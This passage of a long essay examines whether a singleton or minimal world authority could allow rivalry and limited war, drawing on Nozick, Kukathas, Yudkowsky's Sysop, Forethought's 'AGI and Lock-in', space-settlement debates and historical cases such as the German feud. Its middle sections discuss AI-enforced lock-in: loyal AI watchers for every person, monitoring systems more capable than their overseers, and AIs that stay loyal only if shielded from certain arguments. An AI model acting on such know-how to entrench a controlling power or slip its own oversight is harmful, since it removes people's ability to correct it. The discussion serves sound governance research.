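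The authority could instead cap the prize, for example by guaranteeing each rival 40 and leaving only 20 to fight over. In this model equal rivals each spend a quarter of the contested prize, so each would now spend 5 even with no limit on spending. The waste is again 10 and each rival again expects 45, but neither can gain by secretly spending more. Constitutional rights do something similar in elections by keeping most of what people value out of the contest. This works only if the authority can divide the prize, and two creeds that claim the same holy site may each refuse half of it.

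Rivals can also do the least that a rule's wording allows. In an October 2025 conversation on the transcript website SayIt, Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, and an AI safety advocate known as plex discussed Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which artificial "Minds" run starships and look after the humans on board. If the Minds competed for power, plex argued, those that used fewer resources on humans would gradually win. A rule that every ship must carry 100,000 conscious humans would only lead each Mind to meet it with as few resources as possible. According to plex, the Culture avoids this because the Minds share enough values to unite against any one of them that does something repulsive, which makes them a kind of singleton. The example shows that a top level has to check both whether everyone obeys a rule and whether the rule still serves its purpose.

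### Six models of a thin top level

Several writers have imagined many communities living under a few common rules. The best-known philosophical version is in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), by the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. He doubted that one kind of community could suit everybody, and proposed a framework in which people may found whatever communities they like but may not impose them on others. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children*, Nozick's minimal state would prevent aggression between communities and protect the right to leave them. The communities need not be libertarian. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) gives the examples of a community with private property beside a commune, and a community that centers public life on a form of worship beside a secular one.

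The blogger Scott Alexander gives a more detailed version in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), included in Slate Star Codex Abridged. A wizard reveals a group of unknown islands and gives a ship to anyone who can gather enough like-minded people for a colony. A united government, UniGov, commands an army to which every community contributes. It uses the army against invaders and, if necessary, against communities whose carbon emissions threaten the others. It also stops communities from broadcasting unwanted media at each other, and gives a free ticket out to anyone who asks at one of its embassies. UniGov charges higher taxes to people who benefit from a community's expensive schools and then move away to avoid its taxes.

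In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas also describes an archipelago, but without a UniGov. He argues that a free society is a set of competing and overlapping jurisdictions, and rejects a hierarchy of superior and subordinate authorities. Communities tolerate each other, and their power over their own members has few limits beyond bans on slavery and physical coercion. This is not a singleton, although Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005) notes that Kukathas does not reject every role for the state. A singleton could still tolerate communities as he proposes while keeping the supreme authority he wants to avoid.

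In two of the models, the top authority is a machine. The inconspicuous enforcer in Bostrom's note is a superintelligent machine that might only guarantee security or carry out some other minimal task of government. It might even increase diversity, if that served its goals, by using evolutionary algorithms, which generate variants and select among them.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes such a machine, the Sysop, more fully. It would act as an operating system for all the matter in the solar system. People could do as they liked with whatever they controlled, but if someone tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, the Sysop would refuse, much as a computer reports an "illegal operation".

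Yudkowsky's argument starts from *Diaspora*, a novel by Greg Egan in which most people live as software in self-governing "polises". He asks why they are all at peace. If attack is easier than defence, one aggressive polis could swallow the rest, and with enough polises one will eventually appear. If defence is perfect, a ruler could create and torture trillions of victims in a "hell polis", and nobody outside could reach them. A single system underneath every polis, which he calls a Sysop, would prevent both. Yudkowsky expected a benevolent AI to choose this arrangement, but he would drop the idea if somebody showed that neither danger was real or that a Sysop would not help.

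The political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, describes a world state with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. Member states would lose the freedom to make war on their own, but could keep control of their culture, economy and local politics. They could also keep their armies, which the world state might hire to enforce its decisions. Poverty and pollution would remain political issues, and groups would still struggle for recognition, but enforceable law would govern those struggles. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, disputes that a world state is inevitable, but Wendt's account of what it would leave alone does not depend on that claim.

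| Model | Who enforces | What is forbidden | Whether people may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's enforcer | A superintelligent machine | Threats to security, and perhaps little else | Bostrom gives no rule |
| Nozick's framework | A minimal state | Aggression between communities | Yes, for another community |
| Kukathas's archipelago | No single authority | Slavery and physical coercion | Yes, but nobody has to help them |
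| Yudkowsky's Sysop | An AI that controls all matter | Abusing or attacking others | They may choose between Earth and life as software, but the Sysop governs both |
| Alexander's Archipelago | UniGov and its joint army | War, dangerous emissions, unwanted media, obstructing departure | Yes, with free transport and a capital that admits everyone |
| Wendt's world state | A common power, perhaps through national armies | Organised violence that it has not authorised | It could stop member states from seceding |

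None of these models provides for war against an unwilling opponent. Nozick, Alexander and Wendt rule out war between communities, and the Sysop would block the first attack. Bostrom's definition of a singleton would allow a top level that tolerates limited wars, but his own example of a background condition is security. Including war among the permitted conflicts therefore requires an argument that these writers do not supply.

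### Responsibility for permitted harm

An authority that could stop a war and chooses not to bears some responsibility for the deaths. Many philosophers think doing harm is worse than allowing it, and most people would blame a killer more than a bystander. The fighters would remain responsible for what they did, but the authority would have less of an excuse than an ordinary bystander.

Today a state can often justify staying out of a foreign war by saying that intervention might fail or draw in another great power. A singleton can't give the second reason, because it has no rival great power. It has probably also removed other forms of protection. If it forbids a province to own missiles and forbids the neighbours to send troops, the province has nobody else to turn to when attacked, which gives the singleton a stronger duty to defend it. Even if the singleton stays out of the war, it influences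 who wins, because it decides which weapons the rivals may use and how much they may spend.

Wendt's criticism of sovereignty supports the same conclusion. He argues that sovereign states can kill people outside their borders without having to answer to them, and he asks whether that is not itself despotism. A top-level authority that let its provinces make war would leave them this power despite being able to remove it.

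The authority has good reasons for leaving small conflicts alone. Stopping a fight may also kill people, an agency that investigated every quarrel would need informers everywhere, and it might misjudge who was in the right. These reasons weaken as the number of victims grows. A war is also hard to overlook, so stopping one requires less prying than stopping a family feud. At the least, the authority would need to justify the harm it permits, to the people who suffer it as well as to those who wanted to fight.

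### Autonomy, consent and learning

One argument for permitting conflict is that people should be free to live by their own convictions, even when this causes conflict with others. Kukathas holds that conscience is the most important human motivation, and that respecting it means not forcing people to live against it. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, compares this with the view of the philosopher Will Kymlicka, who values toleration because it serves individual autonomy. Kymlicka would therefore not tolerate a group that denied its girls an education. Kukathas treats toleration as a first principle, so he would leave such a group alone, partly to preserve the peace.

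Either view could support broad freedom for creeds to argue and compete. Neither gives much support to war, because people in the path of an army lose the power to live by their own convictions. Even if a province sincerely believes that it must conquer its neighbour, the consciences of the neighbour's people also count.

Consent is a better argument for violent conflict, if the fighters are all volunteers. If two groups of adults agree to settle a dispute by combat on an empty island, understand the risks and harm nobody else, they can reasonably ask why the top level should stop them. But few wars are like this. Conscripts have not agreed to fight, and a recruit from a poor village may have had no other way to earn a living. A volunteer may also change his mind on the first day. The top level could require that anyone be free to surrender or go home at any time, which would make the war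 more like a dangerous sport, but few commanders could hold a line under that rule.

Nozick made the argument from learning. He thought people were too complicated for anyone to work out the best society in advance, so it was better to let many groups try their own ideas. Communities that people dislike would lose members, and others would copy the successful ones. An idea that failed once could get another chance when conditions changed. Nozick called this process a filter, in contrast to a design.

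His filter works through people's decisions to stay or leave. It therefore supports competition for members, and probably for customers and votes, but not war, because an army can defeat a community that everyone wanted to join. War mostly shows who is better at fighting. Even when survivors learn something from a war, the people killed in it don't benefit.

### Victims who cannot object, and children

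The hell polis is the extreme case of a conflict with unwilling victims, since people whom a ruler creates in order to torture have not consented and cannot leave. Yudkowsky still takes seriously the objection that a Sysop would make many people unhappy merely by existing. He writes that if their unhappiness outweighed the suffering in the hell polises, several independent civilisations would be the better outcome, but that a Sysop could keep such unhappiness small by staying out of sight until someone tried to do harm. Weighing the two against each other seems right for mild harms, where heavy policing may be worse than the offence, but it is hard to believe that dislike of a hidden enforcer could outweigh the torture of trillions.

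Children are a more ordinary problem, because they do not choose the community they grow up in. *Living According to Conscience* (Baccarini and Perhat, 2021) quotes Kukathas admitting that his liberal order could include female genital mutilation and ritual scarring, and that it would leave children "at the mercy of their groups". He finds this troubling but accepts it because he does not want states to decide what is morally right among people with different standards.

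According to *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration*, liberals who put autonomy first tend to be sceptical that parents should have an extensive right to educate their children as they see fit, while those who put toleration first tend to support such a right. Alexander favours intervention. His UniGov enforces strict laws on child-rearing and sends a teacher to every community to tell children about the other communities and how to reach an official who can help them leave.

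A strict religious community could object that this lesson is not neutral. If the community teaches that the outside world is wicked, a compulsory class about that world's attractions contradicts its teaching, and UniGov has taken a side in a dispute between creeds that it promised to stay out of. The objection has some force against lessons but much less against laws that protect children's bodies, because a child who hears about other communities can still decide to stay, while a girl cannot undo a mutilation by leaving at eighteen. A top level with few powers would have most reason to use them against irreversible harm.

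### When the right to leave is enough

If people can leave a community freely, there is at least some reason to think that those who stay accept its rules. Kukathas requires very little for someone to count as free to leave. He imagines Fatima, a wife and mother in a village, who is content with her life. Nobody would stop her from leaving, so he considers her free, even if she does not know that leaving is possible.

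Baccarini and Perhat reply with the example of a second woman, Meliha, whose only right is to leave. She hates her life and thinks her community's treatment of women is outrageous, but she stays, only because she does not know that women live differently anywhere else. Nobody coerces her, yet she lives in a way she cannot in good conscience accept, which is what Kukathas wants to prevent.

In a second version of the story, Meliha knows about better communities, but she would probably die on the journey without help. If she survived, she would have no skills for life in an open society. Baccarini and Perhat conclude that people have a real right to leave only if they know about the alternatives, have the abilities needed to take them up, and have the prospect of a decent life afterwards.

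Kukathas replies that every choice involves giving something up, and that an employer who raises a worker's wages gives her more to lose by leaving but does not wrong her. This is a fair point about wages, but the employer has improved one of the worker's options, while Meliha's community has made all her other options miserable. Another objection is that cultures disagree about what a decent life is. Baccarini and Perhat borrow a reply from the political theorist Brian Barry, who observed that people everywhere have punished their enemies in much the same ways, with physical pain, imprisonment and hunger. A top level could therefore protect people who leave from these harms without adopting a complete theory of the good life.

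A right to leave also requires somewhere to go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* treats the right to exit and the right to exclude as separate rights, and they can conflict. If every community may turn newcomers away, someone who is free to leave may find that no other community will take them. The capital in Alexander's Archipelago, which has to admit everyone, therefore matters as much as the free ticket. Large communities can also be hard to leave even when nobody stops people from going. Constantin (2014), in *exit voice and empire*, points out that a dominant group offers so many advantages of scale that its critics often do better by trying to shift it slightly than by starting again elsewhere.

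Enforcing the right to leave can itself cause harm. In Alexander's story, if anyone in a community tries to keep a member from leaving, UniGov burns the city and salts the fields. He is presumably exaggerating, but such a punishment would fall mainly on people who had done nothing wrong, some of whom might have wanted to leave themselves. Punishing only the people responsible would be fairer, but UniGov would have to identify them.

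The freedom to leave does less to justify a war than to justify a strict church. Someone who leaves a church may lose friends and status, but a family that flees a battlefield also loses its home, and gets nothing in return unless somebody compensates it. If two provinces fight over an inhabited valley, the residents' freedom to move away does not show that they agreed to the fighting. The top level would need their agreement beforehand, and if many refused, it would have to keep the armies out.

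And the right covers only movement between communities. People who stayed on Earth in Yudkowsky's scenario would still live under the Sysop, and Wendt's world state could prevent secession. Anyone who objects to the ground rules has nowhere else to go, and needs what the economist Albert Hirschman called "voice", a say in how an institution governs. In *Exit and Voice*, Carson criticises libertarians for ranking exit above voice, though he grants that getting round an oppressive state's policy is often easier than changing it. Under a singleton, people could get round a bad rule only where the top level failed to enforce it.

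## How much must the top level control, and how far can it reach?

A top level that could watch everyone would rarely fail to enforce its rules. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues in detail that this is possible. They imagine a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They ask whether an institution that used AGI could stay in power for millions of years.

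### A watcher for every person

They call such an institution a "dominant institution" and assume that it has uncontested military and economic superiority, tries to keep its coercive power for as long as possible, and can produce any number of AI systems that reliably pursue its goals and continue to do so. The argument depends most on the loyal AI systems, and they admit that nobody yet knows how to build such systems.

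Rulers have always depended on soldiers, clerks and farmers, who can refuse to work. A dominant institution could use loyal AIs to command its forces, gather intelligence and produce its energy, so a general strike would not bring it down, and other people could harm it only by attacking it. In principle it could replace the whole population with loyal machines, but Forethought considers this far beyond what stability requires. It could instead assign a loyal AI to watch each person all the time, which is less extreme but probably still more than necessary. Assuming each AI is as capable as a human, it would do the job at least as well as a loyal human who followed that person everywhere.

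A watcher would sometimes miss things, but overthrowing a world government takes many steps. If a plot has ten visible steps, and the watcher has an even chance of missing each one, the whole plot goes unnoticed about once in a thousand attempts. Each time the institution discovered a mistake, it could correct the weakness behind it. AI systems that were not loyal would be harder to watch than people, because a system much more capable than its watcher might do things whose purpose the watcher did not understand. The institution might therefore need to have the most advanced AI and forbid anyone from building a better one.

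Forethought estimates the cost of surveillance from the price of computing. In 2022, eight of Nvidia's A100 chips cost about $10 an hour to rent, and together they probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. At that price, running one AI watcher continuously would cost about $88,000 a year. Running one for each of eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion, roughly seven times the world's annual output at the time, and there were only enough chips for a few million watchers. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. After ten years, the cost would still exceed the world's 2022 output at the slower rate, but would be a little over 2 per cent of it at the faster rate. AGI might also make the world much richer, so Forethought expects that even constant individual surveillance would take only a small share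 of what a future economy could produce.

This estimate leaves out the harm to the people under surveillance, who could no longer confide in a doctor or a friend without a government agent listening. The report points out that an institution able to prevent every revolution could still let its population change it by voting. But voters would need to be sure that the watchers would not report their votes or punish them for what they said before the election.

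The main exception to the argument is an alien civilisation, which might already be stronger than the institution when they first meet. Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) objects to Bostrom's definition of a singleton because no agency could prevent the end of the universe, but self-protection makes more sense as protection against other agents.

### The minimum controls

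The report also describes how little control would be enough, though it marks this answer as more speculative. A dominant institution would have to control access to military capabilities, prevent anyone from escaping its reach, and possibly limit the spread of some ideas.

Military control covers both defence and attack. A province that wanted to become too strong to conquer would need a huge build-up if the institution were far stronger than everyone else, and that build-up would be easy to detect even without much surveillance. An attacker would have to cause destruction all over the world, because the institution could keep copies of everything important in many places. Preventing such an attack might require extensive surveillance. But any civilisation that wanted to survive would face the same problem, so Forethought does not count this as a drawback specific to keeping one institution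 in power.

People who escaped could build their own civilisation and might eventually return as a threat. The institution would therefore have to prevent unauthorised space travel, at least until it controlled all the resources that runaways could reach.

The institution probably doesn't need to control ideas. Authoritarian governments censor partly because they depend on people who might change their minds, such as army officers who read a banned pamphlet and then refuse to fire on a crowd. If loyal AIs did all the essential work, the rest of the population could believe anything without endangering the institution. Forethought gives two possible exceptions. Some AI systems might stay loyal only if they never encountered certain arguments, so the institution would have to keep those arguments from becoming common. Or the institution might rely on an AI design that was reliable but not the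 most capable, and would then have to suppress the knowledge needed to build a more capable one.

Cybersecurity is the report's main uncertainty about this minimum. A hack might cause worldwide damage if power is centralised, but much less if it is dispersed. Keeping copies in many places protects against a local disaster such as an earthquake, but if every copy runs the same software, a single flaw may disable them all or turn the institution's own forces against it. The institution could run several independently written systems, but it would have to pay for all of them and resolve conflicts between them. A cyberweapon is also harder to find than a missile, because it needs no uranium or launch site and a few people with ordinary computers might be able to write it. If one such program could defeat the top level, even this narrow form of military control might require inspectors to read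 a great deal of private software.

### What could be left alone

If Forethought is right about the minimum, a dominant institution could leave most rivalries alone. Churches could compete for converts, firms for customers and parties for provincial office, since winning would not normally enable any of them to defeat the institution. It could even ignore a sect that preached its overthrow, as long as the sect had no dangerous weapons. Two provinces using rifles to fight over a valley would not threaten it either.

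The top level could not ignore two provinces that were developing engineered viruses, even if each meant to use them only against the other. It would also have to stop a competition between AI laboratories before one of them built a system better than the top level's own, and prevent the losers of a quarrel from leaving to found an independent state in space. Sabotage between firms is harder to classify, because a program that breaks into a competitor's computers may also work on the top level's.

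This minimum covers only what the institution needs to survive. An army with rifles could massacre a village without endangering the institution, so the institution's duty to protect people would require it to stop many conflicts that don't threaten its survival.

### Three ways to lose control from below

Even if the top level starts out far stronger than everyone else, permitted conflict might change that. Rivals might arm themselves too heavily, one of them might grow too large to govern, or factions might fight to take over the top level.

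Rivals can become dangerous to the top level without meaning to. Suppose the top level has ten times the forces of either of two hostile provinces. If each province doubles its arsenal every five years to keep up with the other, and the top level's forces stay the same, either province could match the top level in about 17 years. The two together could do so in about 12. One warning sign is both provinces continuing to buy more arms when their original dispute has grown no worse. Secret weapons are harder to notice, but building them takes materials and skilled people, which can reveal the work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because their physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

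The top level could limit the provinces' combined arsenals and inspect their laboratories. It could also give provinces less reason to arm by promising to defend any that were attacked. But inspectors would learn commercial secrets, and the promise would draw the top level into quarrels it might otherwise have avoided. If it expanded its own forces instead, taxpayers in the provinces would have to fund both those forces and the provincial forces competing with them in an arms race.

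A competitor can also outgrow the top level without breaking any rule. A province with 5 per cent of the world's output that grows by 7 per cent a year, while everyone else grows by 2 per cent, will produce half of the total in about 60 years. Forethought thinks it implausible that a new technology would let a previously powerless faction overpower a dominant one, but that doesn't cover a province that has gained power over decades of permitted growth. The report's summary lists a competitor of similar economic or military strength among the things a dominant institution would have to prevent.

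A large competitor is most dangerous when the top level depends on it. If only one firm can supply the chips in the top level's own computers, officials may put off a ruling against that firm for fear of its response. Such a delay is a better warning sign than the firm's size. The remedy is to keep a second supplier for everything essential and, if necessary, to break up the largest firms. This means paying for duplicate factories and giving up some of the savings of large-scale production. A firm close to the size that triggers a break-up would also have a reason to stop improving, or to hide its growth in companies that were separate only on paper. A firm that has done nothing wrong will call an early break-up unjust, but if the top level waits, the firm may become indispensable and be able to prevent it.

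Factions that fight for control of the top level may not want to weaken it. How hard they fight depends on what the winner gets. In Tullock's contest, two equal rivals together spend half the value of the prize. With n equal rivals, the total is (n − 1)/n of the prize, so ten factions would spend 90 per cent of it. If control of the top level is worth 1,000, the ten factions waste 900 between them, but they waste only 90 if the top level has few favours to hand out and control of it is worth 100.

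Many governments have fallen because their soldiers joined a coup or refused to stop one. Forethought argues that AI forces loyal to the institution's own goals would remove this danger. But somebody has to set those goals, and if they can ever be changed, factions can fight over who may change them. One warning sign would be political parties shifting from competing for votes to competing for jobs among the engineers who write the AI systems' instructions and the auditors who test them.

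The top level could make itself a less attractive target for capture by giving up powers it did not need. It could also require several independent bodies to agree before anyone changed its goals. That requirement would slow it down in an emergency, and a single body could block a necessary reform. Narrow powers give little protection if whoever captures the top level can widen them, since a group that controls the only large army can start collecting new taxes. Constitutional safeguards would therefore have to bind that group too.

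### Treating every dispute as a threat

Each of these remedies gives the top level another reason to interfere. If it used all of them whenever it suspected something, it would end most permitted conflict. Bostrom points out that not every singleton would try to expand its powers. But human officials would often have a reason to overreact, because an official who ignores a real plot may be responsible for a catastrophe, while raiding an innocent laboratory mostly harms the laboratory.

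False alarms would also greatly outnumber real threats. Suppose inspectors check 10,000 laboratories, one of which is building a forbidden weapon. If their test almost always detects a real weapon but wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent laboratories, it will raise about 100 false alarms. A top level that closed every flagged laboratory would probably stop the weapon, but it would also close about 100 innocent ones.

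The philosopher John Danaher describes a similar problem in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018). If every minimally plausible catastrophe justified precautions, many everyday activities would call for extreme caution. He adds that people who reason this way are the most likely to attack first over a speculative danger. He thinks debates about such risks need a clearer standard for how probable a danger must be to justify action.

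Fear can also make the public accept more control. In *Brightening the Skies* (2022), the planetary scientist Ian Crawford quotes Alexander Hamilton's warning that nations in constant danger will give up liberty for safety, however much they value it. A singleton would have no foreign enemies to frighten people with, but its officials could still exaggerate the danger from provinces or sects.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks suppressing differences is the greater danger. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2018), he blames history's worst atrocities on attempts to impose uniformity. In a note, he says it is conceivable that every realistic singleton would be morally repugnant for the same reason. His examples are mostly governments that wanted to change what people believed or to destroy whole groups. They are strong evidence against a top level that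 tried to end disagreement, but weaker evidence against one that only confiscated missiles.

Two signs of overreach would be investigations that kept increasing while confirmed threats did not, and security courts that tried people who had no weapons and no plan to acquire any. To guard against this, the top level could require evidence that a suspect was gaining a dangerous capability before it intervened, and it could let emergency powers expire unless renewed. The evidence requirement would give some real plotters longer to prepare, because the top level could not act on hostile talk alone.

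### When the police are years away

Even a top level with the right powers must reach offenders in time to use those powers. This is possible on Earth, but no signal can travel faster than light, and the nearest star beyond the Sun is about four light years away. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across. The table shows how long people would wait after calling for help if the centre replied at once and sent a ship at a quarter of the speed of light.

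| Distance from the centre | The centre receives the call | Its orders arrive | Its police arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 light years | 4 years | 8 years | 20 years |
| 20 light years | 20 years | 40 years | 100 years |
| 100,000 light years | 100,000 years | 200,000 years | 500,000 years |

The philosopher Émile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, used this problem in an argument against settling space. In a 2018 essay for Nautilus, Torres asks what use a government would be if its police took three weeks to respond to a robbery. Torres argues that people in separate settlements would evolve into different species, partly by natural selection but mostly by altering their own bodies and brains. Their languages, religions and ways of thinking would also diverge, until they could no longer judge each other's intentions. One settlement would then build defences, its neighbour would mistake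 them for preparations to attack, and both would arm. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, and it can lead to war even when both sides want peace.

On Earth, a government with a monopoly on force can end a security dilemma between citizens, but Torres thinks space is too large for such a government. Settlements could not rely on deterrence either. With perhaps billions of species in the Galaxy, the victims of an attack might not know whom to retaliate against, and new weapons might destroy them before they could respond. Torres's examples of such weapons include redirected asteroids and a particle accelerator that might destroy the universe, if physics allows it.

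The political scientist Daniel Deudney inspired Torres and made his own argument in *Dark Skies* (2020). According to *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney*, he is mostly concerned with settlements inside the solar system. Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?* lists six dangers that he thinks settlement would increase. One is "malefic geopolitics", in which different environments produce divided cultures. Another is the amplification of natural threats, such as asteroids that people could steer towards an enemy. According to Crawford, Deudney also fears that hostile colonies would push a world government on Earth towards tyranny. That government would no longer be universal, since there would be many others.

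Deudney's concern is less about slow communication. Crawford points out that a message takes at most 20 minutes to reach Mars and about 5 hours to reach Pluto, while a letter from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks in 1787. Crawford therefore thinks one federation could govern the whole solar system. He also thinks every colony should belong to it from the start, so that none becomes an outside threat. The comparison works for laws and court rulings but less well for police. A trip to Mars takes about seven months with present rockets, so the federation would need officers who already lived there.

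### Why a distant war might not happen

Ćirković argues that Torres treats very different distances alike. He considers delays of minutes or hours trivial, and delays of years or decades comparable to those in ancient empires, especially if people come to live much longer. He thinks only delays of millennia or more would have some of the effects Torres describes.

He also doubts that anyone would fight a war between stars. The attackers would have to carry everything they needed between stars, while the defenders could concentrate their forces at home. If the defenders were losing, they could destroy whatever the attackers had come to take. And as long as billions of stars had no defenders, settling one of those would be easier. Ćirković calculates that tearing apart the Galaxy's stars would take at least ten million years or so, and more energy than 3,000 Suns would release if converted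 entirely into energy.

Danaher suspects that isolation would reduce conflict, since colonies that shared no resources and rarely communicated would have little to fight over. He also notes that Torres's argument, as he reconstructs it, shows only that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war, not that one is likely.

These replies make settlement look safer, but they do not help a singleton govern it. If the defenders of a star system have an overwhelming advantage, they have it against both pirates and the singleton's police. A system that rebelled successfully could then keep its independence, so the singleton would have to station its enforcers there before any rebellion began.

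### Carrying the rules along

Forethought thinks that an institution could spread over such distances without losing its character. If every expedition had stable values, each settlement could stay true to the original institution even after losing contact with the others. Two settlements that met much later might have developed different procedures, but they could resolve the differences by a method both had kept since departure.

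Suppose two expeditions reach the same star from opposite directions. If they had agreed before leaving that the first to land would get the star and the second would get fuel to travel on, neither would have to ask Earth for a ruling. But they would need reliable evidence of who had landed first, and each would have to trust that the other still followed the agreement.

This could also work if the settlers changed as much as Torres expects. Only the enforcers on each ship would need stable values, and the inhabitants could develop new religions, or even new bodies, within the ground rules. Enforcers would never have to cross interstellar space to police a settlement, because each one would have its own from the start. It is debatable whether they would still form one agency, since they could not make new decisions together. But they would share the same values, so the arrangement might still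 be a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense.

The drawback is that the rules could hardly change after departure. Consulting settlements at both ends of the Galaxy about an amendment would take some 200,000 years. If each settlement amended the rules on its own, their rules would soon differ. Settlements might therefore handle the same unforeseen problem differently, and settlers would carry any mistake in the original rules wherever they went.

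Some enforcers might also fail. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) argues that even a very small risk adds up over many independent settlements and long periods. For example, if 1,000 settlements each had a one-in-a-million chance of a disastrous failure per century, the chance of at least one failure within 100,000 years would be about 63 per cent. The effect of one failure would depend on the weapons available. If Ćirković is right about defence, a single settlement might be lost to tyranny while the others remained safe. But if any settlement could release something unstoppable, such as self-copying machines that destroyed every civilisation they found, one failure might end them all.

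The uncertainty about weapons is a reason to delay settlement. Torres argues that every further delay is desirable. In *The Case Against the Stars* (2026), Caleb Peppiatt argues that people should first demonstrate robust safeguards against suffering, and until then do nothing effectively irreversible, such as founding independent colonies that could expand further. Ćirković objects that if humanity stays at home, alien civilisations may take the stars instead. But Forethought cites models in which humans probably would not meet another civilisation for billions of years, so a delay of a few centuries would be unlikely to decide who settled the Galaxy.

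A top level that wanted to delay settlement would have its best chance before a ship left, when it could inspect the crew and cargo. It might still be able to intervene after departure if the ship was slow. A ship travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light would take 400 years to reach the nearest star. Police who set out 360 years later in a ship ten times as fast would arrive at the same time. But if the settlers already had the fastest ship anyone could build, the police would never catch them.

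## What do federations, empires and insect colonies show?

No government has ruled a colony around another star, but many rulers have tried to keep armed neighbours from fighting while letting each run its own affairs. The Holy Roman Empire relied mainly on a court, Tokugawa Japan on hostages and limits on arms, and the United States before its Civil War on a written constitution. None was a singleton, since each had foreign rivals, but each had an authority that tried to allow rivalry and prevent war. Ants, bees and wasps have a similar problem, and biologists have compared many more cases of it.

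### The lawful feud and the ban of 1495

In late medieval Germany, a nobleman with a grievance could legally go to war over it. *Putting the Violence Back in the Late Medieval German Feud* (Sharp, 2024) sets out the rules as the historian Otto Brunner reconstructed them in 1939. The nobleman needed a claim that a court could have heard, such as a right to toll revenue. He had to declare his enmity by letter or herald, preferably three days in advance. He could then plunder and burn his opponent's property and hold the opponent's peasants for ransom, but he was expected not to kill the opponent. In most cases a mediator, often a high-ranking noble or churchman, eventually arranged a settlement.

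The German feud was close to the limited war that a singleton might permit, except that it gave bystanders very little protection. In *The Feud in Early Modern Germany*, Zmora describes the historian Gadi Algazi's view that the lords ran something like a protection racket. On this view, the lords fought each other, but the victims were almost all peasants, who then needed a lord to protect them. Other historians have found serious problems in Algazi's account, and Sharp also rejects parts of it, but he agrees that scholars have made the feud look too orderly. In three feuds between 1336 and 1449, he finds frequent violence between nobles and sexual violence against women who took no part in the fighting. A singleton might do better, because the feud's rules were mostly custom and no authority was strong enough to enforce them reliably. But the German record gives little reason to expect fighters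 to respect such limits on their own.

On 7 August 1495, at an assembly in Worms, King Maximilian I banned feuds altogether. Baumbach notes in *Ewiger Landfrieden 1495* that rulers had announced similar restrictions several times since 1467, but this was the first permanent ban. Under its terms, translated in German History in Documents and Images' *Imperial Reform (1495)*, nobody of any rank could make war on another, besiege a castle, burn a village or help anyone who did. Anyone who broke the peace became an outlaw, and others could seize him and his property. His fiefs (lands held from a lord) went back to the lord, and any alliance that protected him was void. Neighbours had to join the pursuit as though they had suffered the injury themselves. Maximilian also banned soldiers who had no lord, whom anyone planning a private war could readily recruit.

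People with a quarrel now had to go to court. Ranieri (2012), in *Reichskammergericht (Imperial Chamber Court)*, describes the Empire's new supreme court as compensation for the lost right to feud. The victim of an attack or an imperial prosecutor could bring a case there, and subjects could sue their rulers. The court also heard appeals from the princes' own courts. The princes kept their territories and laws, and could still compete peacefully for land and status. Even religious disputes partly moved to court. Ludin (2019), in *The Reformation Suits*, studies the lawsuits brought between 1521 and 1555 after cities and princes broke existing laws by reforming their churches in the Lutheran manner.

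The court was weak because it had no army. If an outlaw held a fortress, the chief judge had to ask the king and the annual assembly of princes and cities to send troops. Maximilian and the assembly also agreed on a tax, the Common Penny, to pay for law and order and for defence against the Turks. The tax failed, and the Empire returned to collecting contributions from its members, so it depended on princes to enforce judgments against other princes.

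### How far private war declined

Historians disagree about how quickly the ban worked. Zmora (1998), in *The decline of the feud*, writes that what is considered the last knightly feud had ended a few years before 1574, more than seventy years after the ban. Carroll (2023), in *Rethinking the Feud*, finds that feuding was still widespread at the end of the sixteenth century. By his account, violence among the elite peaked only in the 1610s and gradually came under control in the early eighteenth century. They may partly disagree about what counts as a feud. Knights could have stopped sending formal declarations of enmity while nobles kept attacking each other without them or fighting duels. But even if the earlier date is right, the ban took about three generations to end feuding.

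It is also unclear how much credit the court deserves. Lawsuits boomed after 1555, perhaps because nobles were suing each other instead of fighting, but Carroll thinks the boom shows growing social conflict more than a decline in violence. Lazarus von Schwendi, a military commander, told the emperor in 1574 that better manners, schools and above all printed books had softened the Germans, with some help from earlier emperors. Neither he nor later historians could separate these causes, because they all changed over the same decades.

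The ban was least effective against the strongest members. A knight with thirty horsemen could not hold out for long against an alliance of princes, but the princes themselves had armies and foreign allies. Many of them fought each other and the emperor in the Thirty Years' War (1618–48), and in 1740 Prussia invaded Silesia, which belonged to the Austrian Habsburgs. Wilson (2014), in *Prussia and the Holy Roman Empire 1700–40*, reports that historians since the 1960s have come to credit the Empire's institutions with settling internal conflicts and repelling outside attacks. So a weak top level could still be useful, even though it could not restrain a member as powerful as Prussia. The last emperor dissolved the Empire in 1806, after Napoleon defeated him.

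### Hostages in Tokugawa Japan

The Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers of Japan, had much more power over their lords. Tokugawa Ieyasu became shogun in 1603, after a long period of civil war, and his family ruled until 1867. According to *Meaning of the Sankin Kotai System* (Kodama, 1998), the shogun's vassals included about 260 territorial lords, called daimyo. Each governed his own domain. According to Shippensburg University's *Tokugawa Political System*, the shoguns directly controlled about a quarter of the country's arable land, so no single lord could easily match them.

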